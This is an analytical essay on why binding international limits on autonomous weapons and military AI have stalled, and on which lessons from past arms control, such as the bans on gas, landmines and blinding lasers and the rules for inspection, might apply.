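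A ban on use alone would also let countries develop, build and store the weapons they had agreed not to use. That may be better than nothing, because governments sometimes keep such promises. But a country with 100,000 of these drones in storage could break its promise within hours, and its rivals would want stockpiles too.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an article by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, on why China did not sign the declaration in A Coruña. Jin argues that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop it, and that the declaration's vague principles could preserve the West's lead. He adds that secrecy makes rules hard to verify, which creates "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Jin is a journalist interpreting Chinese policy, but Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper and unlikely to stray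 far from the official view.

In its official account of the summit, China promised both to automate its forces further as its security requires and to stay out of any AI arms race. The two promises are compatible if China builds only what it needs for defence, but neither the United States nor Taiwan can easily check whether it does.

### Arms race or security dilemma?

Paul Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for states' pursuit of military AI. In his 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he pointed out that scholars use the term when rivals drive each other to build up their militaries unusually fast, and that military AI then took up only a small share of defence budgets. He thought the real danger was a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and arm in response. Governments that believe they are in a race may also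 skip tests and field unsafe systems, whether or not their rivals are ahead.

The budget argument is weaker than it was. The Pentagon's latest budget request for its autonomous warfare group is about 240 times the group's initial funding, though some of the increase may be existing work under a new name. Kempkey and colleagues, writing five years after Scharre, consider arms-race dynamics "already observable". But rapid growth in spending alone doesn't show that rivals are responding to each other. Russia is building drones mainly to win the war it is already fighting, and would probably be doing so even if the Pentagon had no such programme.

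Scharre's distinction is still useful because it separates governments driven by fear from those driven by ambition. Two frightened governments may be in an assurance game, in which each would show restraint if it expected the other to, and better information about each other's plans could calm them. Such information would do little to restrain a government that wants superiority for its own sake, and might help it gain that superiority.

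The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is mildest when defence is stronger than attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, protects a state without threatening its neighbours. Cheap drones may well favour defenders, as they seem to in Ukraine, but states cannot tell defensive drones from offensive ones, because the same airframe and recognition software can stop an invasion or support one.

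Behaviour may be easier to distinguish than equipment. If a navy rules out automatic return fire, its rivals could learn this from exercises and incidents at sea, and be reassured without ever seeing the code. The United States has proposed that governments voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, partly to build confidence. This would be worth doing in a security dilemma, although campaigners understandably see it as a poor substitute for a treaty.

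### Ukraine wants both drones and rules

The table values restraining alone at 0, but for a country that an enemy has already invaded, it could mean losing the war. Suppose that country values it at −10, while arming alone is still worth only 3, the more hopeful assumption. Restraint is then the better choice only if the enemy is at least 92 percent likely to restrain, up from 67 percent with the original value of 0. A threatened government can therefore dislike autonomous weapons as much as any other and still need far more reassurance before it gives them up.

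Russian jamming gives Ukraine an immediate reason to want more autonomous drones. According to RBC-Ukraine, operators increasingly give tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect that reconnaissance drones will fly without an operator, but that a person will still decide whether to strike.

Even so, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one in November 2026, LB.ua reports. Rules based on the experts' definition would not affect most Ukrainian drones, because the definition excludes target lock, their most common form of autonomy. A protocol might also restrict the Russian drones that appear to choose targets alone. Ukraine also has diplomatic reasons not to obstruct the European governments it depends on, which often stress international law.

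The position will be harder to maintain if Ukraine comes to rely on drones that search for their own targets. Some drones can already do this, and jamming gives the army a reason to use that ability more often. A rule that would barely restrict Ukraine today might then take away a weapon that soldiers' lives depend on. Ukraine would be especially unlikely to accept such a rule if Russia did not.

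Ukraine's example may also help explain why Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, have sometimes abstained in UN votes on these weapons. Their governments have to consider fighting a larger army that may not obey the rules, so it would be unfair to treat their hesitation like Russia's.

### How much does the veto explain?

Many supporters of a treaty blame the voting procedure. Panama's delegate complained in September that some countries had turned consensus into a veto, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the organisation's officials as saying states had been "weaponizing" consensus.

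The procedure certainly weakens texts that are already weak. The experts worked on the understanding, recorded in a draft by the GGE on LAWS, that nothing had consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so a government that disliked one paragraph could hold up all the others. Large delegations also had an advantage in the final hours. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments, according to UNIAN's account of a Washington Post report.

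But the consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. The veto matters most when a powerful country has a strong reason to use it. In 2003 the same convention produced a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which did not require armies to give up a useful weapon. Both Russia and the United States later joined it.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, and the 138 governments that voted in 2025 to work towards negotiations would be more than enough to write their own treaty. But Singapore's delegate said that a binding treaty, though it may be the gold standard, would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons did not join. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them out of the convention. The veto therefore explains why there is no treaty much better than it explains why the leading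 military powers have accepted no limits.

### Different fears need different rules

Governments and campaigners agree that autonomous weapons are dangerous, but they often have different dangers in mind. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes two people who want binding rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, objects to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions, and says better technology can't fix that. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute worries that criminals and armed groups will be able to buy or build these weapons.

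If Hinds is right, governments should ban autonomous weapons that target people, even very accurate ones. Hehir's concern calls for export controls and well-guarded depots, and a ban on use by armies would not be enough. A government that mainly fears a flash war needs limits on automatic return fire, while one that mainly fears bombing the wrong building needs testing and better data. Other countries worry that rules will restrict advanced technology to a few holders, a complaint that Iran has made and that Jin attributes to China.

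A treaty could contain all of these rules, but each addition gives another government a reason to object. The choice of forum also affects which dangers get attention. Governments created the convention to deal with weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, so its experts spend most of their time on the law that protects civilians and soldiers. Accidental escalation mostly falls outside that subject, although it may be the danger Washington and Beijing share the strongest interest in avoiding.

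The two governments did reach an agreement where they found a common interest. They gave up little in their 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons, because no sensible leader gains from being the only one to let a machine start a nuclear war. In the terms of the table, arming alone is a worse outcome than mutual restraint. Differences in fear can explain why a broad treaty is difficult, but they are a weaker excuse for failing to agree on a narrow one.

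### Do companies stand in the way?

AI companies and arms makers have reason to resist limits on what they can sell. Klare links the American votes against UN resolutions to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work on advanced models. At the September meeting, the Palestinian delegate accused companies and armies of testing new targeting systems on people in the global South, including Palestinians, and then marketing them as "battle-tested". Combat use is a selling point, but this doesn't show that sales determine how governments vote.

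There is little public evidence of lobbying against this treaty. Russia opposes a treaty at least as firmly as the United States does, although it has no independent AI industry with comparable political influence. In the best-documented dispute between a company and a military, Anthropic wanted limits on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon resisted them. Companies probably make governments more reluctant, especially in countries with large arms exports, but governments seem capable of being reluctant without their influence.

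### Armies may set the norms first

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue in their 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that armies create norms by designing, testing and using weapons. A norm is a shared sense of what is acceptable, whether or not it is written down. They question the idea that diplomats write rules and armies then follow them.

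Their main example is air defence. Over several decades, machines took over detecting missiles, identifying them and recommending a response, while the crew's role shrank to supervising the machines and sometimes approving a shot. Hardly anyone debated how much control the crew should keep. By the time diplomats took up the question, it already seemed normal for a human to have only a few seconds to decide whether to press a button.

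Several facts fit this account. The Pentagon exempts ships' missile defences from its senior review, and the experts' definition excludes weapons that home in on a chosen target. Armed forces already had many weapons of both kinds. In its November working paper, the United States cited "State practice" as evidence that autonomy can protect civilians. If practice counts as evidence, countries that deploy these weapons early help decide what the rules will permit.

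Some of this has a simpler explanation. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea is less dangerous to civilians than a drone that hunts for targets in a town, so governments might have exempted it even if nobody had built one. Experience with a weapon can also make governments more cautious, as the retirement of the anti-ship Tomahawk suggests. Still, Bode and Huelss identify a problem with delay that the payoff table leaves out. In the table, earlier choices don't affect later ones, but a government that has already bought drones, trained crews and written its battle plans around them has more to lose by giving them up.

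Kempkey and colleagues suggest that time pressure and scarce resources in wartime may lead governments to field less safe AI systems, and they list the erosion of norms among the ways that small wars could increase larger risks. Shortcuts that an army takes in an emergency can remain after it ends. In November, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

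### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together, but they predict different behaviour. The best test would be to offer the United States and Russia a narrow limit that applied equally to both and included a credible way to detect cheating. A government in a prisoner's dilemma should become more interested as detection improves, while one that expects to win, or thinks the weapons are good for the world, should refuse however good the inspections are. No one has made such an offer for autonomous weapons, so it is too early to accept or reject Brekelmans's diagnosis.

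A treaty negotiated outside the convention would show how much the consensus rule, which gives every state a veto, has prevented binding limits. If France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey joined, that would show the rule had been holding back countries with major arms industries. If they stayed out and most members were states without AI-driven weapons, blaming the rule would look like a mistake.

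Budget papers and intelligence assessments, if governments ever release them, could help answer Scharre's question. If there is an arms race, they would show each side's spending rising after the other's programmes grew, with planners giving that growth as their reason. If there is a security dilemma, they would also show planners mistaking defensive steps for preparations to attack. Records of meetings between companies and officials would show whether a government changed its position after hearing from industry or had already decided.

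The draft due in 2028 will be a good test of Bode and Huelss's argument. Readers can check whether it permits every autonomous function that armies were using in 2026. The argument would look weaker if a major military power accepted a rule that forced it to withdraw a weapon it was already using and still wanted.

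## What made past limits on weapons work, and could they work for AI?

States have given up weapons before, including some they already owned. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to limit weapons, from ancient India to the present. One was a medieval papal ban on the crossbow, which armies ignored. The table shows the cases most relevant to AI.

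| Limit | What states feared | What they gave up | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1899, 1925, 1993) | Cruel deaths, and retaliation in kind | Use in war, later the weapons themselves | Failed in the First World War, mostly held since |
| Bombing of cities (1907, 1939) | Mass killing of civilians | Attacks on undefended towns, later on civilians generally | Collapsed in the Second World War |
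| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | Drowned crews and passengers | Attacks without warning | Collapsed soon after war began |
| US–Soviet nuclear treaties (from 1972) | Surprise attack and a ruinous arms race | Some missiles, most missile defences, warheads above a ceiling | For decades, but the main treaties have ended |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Soldiers blinded for life | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Yes, so far |
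| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Civilian deaths long after a war | Use, production and stocks | Mostly, among members, but five have left |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Unexploded bomblets that kill civilians | Use, production and stocks | Mostly, among members, but Lithuania has left |

### Gas, bombers and submarines

In 1899 European governments agreed not to fire poison gas in shells. In April 1915 German soldiers carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front near Ypres and opened them by hand, and the wind blew the gas toward enemy lines. Germany called this legal because the agreement covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war. That was less than 1 percent of the dead, partly because soldiers soon had protective equipment.

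The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas but hardly used it on the battlefield. A 1925 treaty banned its use, though many governments had reserved the right to reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty mattered less than three other things: generals had learned that gas would not win battles, they expected the enemy to answer with gas, and "no gas" was a rule that nobody could misunderstand. Fear of retaliation seems to have been especially important. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government later used it on people who could not respond in kind.

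Britain and Germany feared the bombing of their cities too, and in September 1939 both accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Hitler at first ordered restraint against Britain, which could hit back. But factories and ports were in cities, and bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. People now fear that automated weapons could escalate a conflict in much the same way, with seconds between the steps instead of days.

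The rules for submarines failed because crews couldn't follow them and survive. The law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another crew. Britain made this worse by arming its merchant ships and telling them to ram submarines. Governments reaffirmed the old rule in 1930 and 1936 without solving the problem. Germany began to drop it within weeks of war breaking out in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

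A rule requiring an operator to approve every drone strike at the last moment would have a similar weakness, because a drone that followed it would be useless whenever the enemy jammed the radio link. It would be much easier to keep a rule that let the drone finish an attack on a target a person had already marked.

### The conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions into those that make states want a limit and those that make a limit workable. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and they can do without it. A weapon can seem horrible because it wounds cruelly, kills indiscriminately or could set off a war or an arms race. Military value matters more than horror. Nuclear weapons are far worse than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job.

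A limit on weapons is workable when its terms are clear, armies can obey it, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and few states need to agree. The ban on blinding lasers meets nearly all of these conditions. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently but allows "dazzlers" that blind for a short time, so armies gave up very little.

A weapons ban can look clearer than it is. Members of the cluster munitions treaty promise never to use cluster munitions, but the treaty's long definition lets them keep several similar weapons. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank munitions. Diplomats could likewise write a simple ban on autonomous weapons and exempt ships' missile defences in the definition.

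Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that it makes little or no difference whether an agreement is legally binding. States have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled anti-satellite weapons without signing anything. This somewhat supports the American preference for voluntary rules on AI, but an understanding between two superpowers that watched each other constantly is a poor model for a code with dozens of signatories.

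These cases can't show how much each condition matters. The limit on gas was clear and gas had modest military value, while the limit on bombing was blurred and bombing seemed very valuable, so either difference could explain why only the first limit held. States may also accept a clear, total ban only when they already know they can do without the weapon. The landmine treaty is a better test, because its wording has stayed the same while some members' need for mines has changed.

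### Leaving when the threat grows

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The treaty's ban was as clear as ever, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed how these countries judged the danger. According to the Russian news outlet RBC, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed to his country's long border with Russia, which never joined the treaty. Finland now plans to make a million mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

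Ukraine has declared the Ottawa Treaty suspended until the fighting there ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the UN, the Canadian government and legal scholars object that members have no right to do this. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but the withdrawal does not take effect if the country is at war when the six months end. This clause is meant to stop governments from dropping the rules just when they matter, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

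A protocol on autonomous weapons under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) would raise the same problem. Leaving takes a year, and a country at war when that year ends remains bound until the fighting stops. Estonia or Poland might therefore decide it is safer never to join. Governments could reserve a right to respond in kind, as many did with gas, but then any accusation of cheating could end the restraint, and accusations about software would be hard to disprove.

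Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected that these treaties exist to govern conduct in war, so following them only until a threat appears undermines the whole system. He is right about the danger, but the five countries had accepted a limit that their most likely enemy had not, and fear of retaliation can't sustain a limit that only one side has accepted.

Most of the 164 states that belonged to the treaty in 2022 are still members, and by that year it had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the withdrawals came too late in the year to explain that.

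The nuclear treaties had a different weakness, which was that they bound only the United States and Russia while other countries were arming. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles broke down in 2019 over Russian violations, but both governments had also complained that it did not bind China. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Two rivals can reach an agreement more easily than twenty, but the agreement loses much of its appeal once a third country starts to arm. A deal on military AI between the United States and China would face the same difficulty with Russia.

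### Three limits on AI

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons meets most of the conditions. The prospect of an AI launch is horrifying, few leaders want to hand over the decision, "no launch without a human order" is nearly as simple a rule as "no gas", and only nine states have the weapons. But Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe how a country uses AI in nuclear command, so compliance would be very hard to check.

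However, secretly breaking such a ban would bring less benefit than with most weapons, because a government that automated its arsenal to make its threats more believable would have to tell its enemies. But a government that fears an attack will kill its leaders before they can respond might want an automatic system as insurance and keep it secret. The existing pledges on human control could grow into a ban of this kind, although one that also covered warning and advice would no longer draw a simple line between what is allowed and what is banned.

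A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is a harder case. An anti-personnel mine is a crude version of such a weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it, without anyone approving the attack. The landmine treaty, including its exception for anti-vehicle mines, is therefore an obvious model. Many people find a machine hunting humans repugnant. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire such weapons unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

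For now, armies would give up little. A pilot could still mark a soldier on the screen and let target lock guide the drone to him, much as an army without blinding lasers can still use dazzlers. But these weapons are likely to become more valuable as jamming gets worse, and the countries under the most pressure would be largely those that have just gone back to mines. Drones are also cheap and widespread, so a ban would need the agreement of many states. And software that can recognise a truck can usually recognise a person, so the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be a single entry in its list of targets. Such a ban would have its best chance if states agreed on it soon, before armies come to depend on these weapons, and if Russia joined.

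Limits on decision-support systems meet the fewest of the conditions that made past limits work. Commanders value the software and already use it every day, and a ranked list on a screen does not horrify people as gas does. The important questions are matters of degree, such as how long an officer should spend on each name, and rules about bombing cities failed partly because they raised the same kind of question. The threat of retaliation in kind also does little to restrain use, because Israel and the United States used their targeting systems against enemies that had nothing comparable.

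A narrower rule might be feasible, such as a ban on attacking people solely because software gave them a high score. Outsiders could rarely prove a violation, but a country's own military lawyers, courts and journalists sometimes can, as Israeli officers showed when they described Lavender. Such limits are therefore more likely to come from national law, or from allies that attach conditions to the intelligence they share, than from a treaty between rivals.

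### Inspecting something that can change overnight

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this case, point out that nuclear inspections rest on physical measurements that experts from any country can repeat.

Inspectors have nothing similar to measure for autonomy. They might confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval, and the next day its owner could send 10,000 such drones an update that removes the wait. A government that cheated on a missile treaty had to build missiles, which took years and left traces, but a software update takes minutes and the owner can reverse it before the next inspection. Inspectors would also learn how the weapon works, which its owner would not want a rival to know.

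Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways around this. Engineers could monitor the software continuously, or build the restriction into the hardware so that a weapon can't fire without a signal from a separate component. Neither method is ready for use. States could instead restrict weapons by features visible from outside, whatever the software does. If they feared swarms of small killer drones, they could ban all small armed drones, just as the missile treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones because inspectors could not easily tell them apart. That would have been a large sacrifice in 2022, and it is almost unthinkable now that Ukraine makes such drones by the million.

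Limits on numbers are more realistic for large machines, because satellites could count uncrewed warships in harbour but not quadcopters in a warehouse. In 1922 five naval powers capped the tonnage of their biggest warships, with Britain and the United States each allowed five tons for every three allowed to Japan. Naval limits of this sort lasted about 14 years.

**Logs of human approvals** are another possibility. Each time an operator approved a strike, the system would record who approved it, when, and what was on the screen. The army would keep the record secret but immediately give an outside body a short code computed from it. If a strike was later disputed, the army could open the record, and the outside body could use the code to check that it hadn't been altered. Such a log might have shown who or what chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It would not reveal whether an army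 had left some weapons out of the system. It also can't show whether the operator was thinking, since the log would look in order even if an officer spent 20 seconds on each name.

Fujimoto and Benz want rival governments to agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may examine, such as its code, training data and logs. But they argue that the tools for a real inspection don't exist yet. Nobody can examine an advanced model and establish that it won't recommend a catastrophic escalation, and research into how such models work has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. They compare the problem to biological weapons, where decades of efforts to agree on inspections have failed because laboratories are private, the knowledge is widely available and the equipment also has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet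 Union was able to sign it in 1972 and keep running a huge secret weapons programme into the 1990s.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues, more hopefully, that with enough preparation, inspectors checking limits on the most computing-intensive AI development would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. This preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

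The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely about different things. Training a very large model takes vast numbers of chips, which inspectors could find and count, whereas a drone can recognise a tank with a $150 module. Chip inspections might therefore help limit the models that rank targets or advise leaders, but not most autonomous weapons. However, armies use versions of large models that companies train for the public, and a limit on military computing would miss these.

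### Measures that need no inspectors

Confidence-building measures are steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to understand without limiting what they may own. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. The two see these measures as a way to reduce the risk in the meantime.

The best precedent is the agreement on incidents at sea that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972, after their ships had harassed and occasionally collided with each other. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Each navy could see what the other was doing, so inspectors didn't have to board ships.

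Scharre and Lamberth think similar rules could govern how autonomous vessels behave near other ships and how armed ones signal that they are about to use force. A software update could still change a vessel's behaviour, but the other navy would notice as soon as the vessel broke a rule. In the scenario where two navies' drones patrol around disputed islands, a minimum distance between patrols would prevent the near-collision that started the shooting.

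Marking uncrewed craft with lights, paint or a radio signal would show the other side that nobody is aboard. In Lin-Greenberg's experiments, officers responded far more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew, which suggests why marking matters. But a commander who knows that he won't kill anyone by shooting at a marked craft might be readier to shoot, so a government could be tempted to leave its drones unmarked or pass them off as crewed.

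An incident hotline would let officers explain an accident before the other side responds. But if an AI weapon does something its makers don't understand, its owner can't explain it convincingly or promise that it won't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want rivals to set up these channels before deploying autonomous weapons. A hotline would work better if the officers who answered it could also share the weapon's records.

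These measures are inexpensive and could help prevent an accidental war, but they don't protect civilians who live near someone on a target list.

### Two ways around a veto

Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can start negotiating without Russia's consent. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties whether to hold a conference, and if a majority agrees, he must convene one and invite every state in the world. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the majority at 65 of the 128 parties and urged governments to use this option if the November conference failed to agree on negotiations.

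By campaigners' counts, a narrow majority of parties is ready to negotiate. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to do so on the basis of the experts' text, so the majority would be lost if two of them declined to say so in writing. Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September, which leaves only a slightly larger margin. Some parties could easily drop out. France and Germany said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, but a year later they preferred a non-binding agreement.

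However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and in 1980 governments adopted the convention without a vote. Opponents can argue that this means consensus, which would restore their veto at the end of the negotiations. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, replies that governments did not vote in 1980 because they couldn't agree on how to vote, and that consensus has been a habit ever since. In 1995 the UN's own lawyers advised that the parties were free to choose another procedure. Rosert recommends a two-thirds majority. The legal argument looks sound, but supporters would have to win a bitter fight over procedure before they could discuss any weapon. A protocol would in any case bind only the states that accepted it.

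The other route is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In October 1996, after the CCW had produced only weak rules on landmines, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a ban, and they did so 14 months after his invitation. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the speed above all to a requirement that governments declare their support for a ban before taking full part in the final talks, which kept opponents from blocking it. The other factors it cites are a firm deadline, the close involvement of campaigners and a two-thirds voting rule. The cluster munitions treaty followed the same pattern and took 15 months. States negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly, which also decides by vote, and adopted it in 2017 with one vote against.

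### If the main powers stay out

The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly not join a treaty made this way, and China and India probably wouldn't either. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban on nuclear weapons.

Human Rights Watch answers that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that don't join. There is some evidence for this. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and many countries outside the cluster munitions treaty have been phasing those weapons out. But states can disregard the stigma under pressure. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Russia has used cluster munitions there throughout the war.

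Much of what the landmine treaty achieved did not depend on the great powers. Its members destroyed their own stocks and cleared their own minefields, which saved lives whether or not Russia signed. A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve less this way, because most of its likely members have few such weapons to destroy and nothing to clear. Its value would depend heavily on countries like Turkey and South Korea, which make and export advanced weapons. If they joined and stopped selling autonomous weapons that target people, fewer would reach armed groups and weak governments. So far both have preferred a non-binding agreement.

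Leaving the convention would also have a drawback. Rosert argues that years of shared talks gradually shift the positions of governments that oppose a rule, and that this influence fades once the supporters meet separately. The definition agreed in September 2026 is a modest example of what shared talks can produce. With a draft due in 2028, supporters could reasonably wait for it while preparing an outside treaty, since the prospect of one might make the objectors more flexible.

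A treaty without the great powers would be most useful for limiting the spread of weapons that target people. It would do nothing to prevent a flash war between the United States and China. An agreement on how the two countries' uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other would do more to prevent one, and only two governments would have to sign it.
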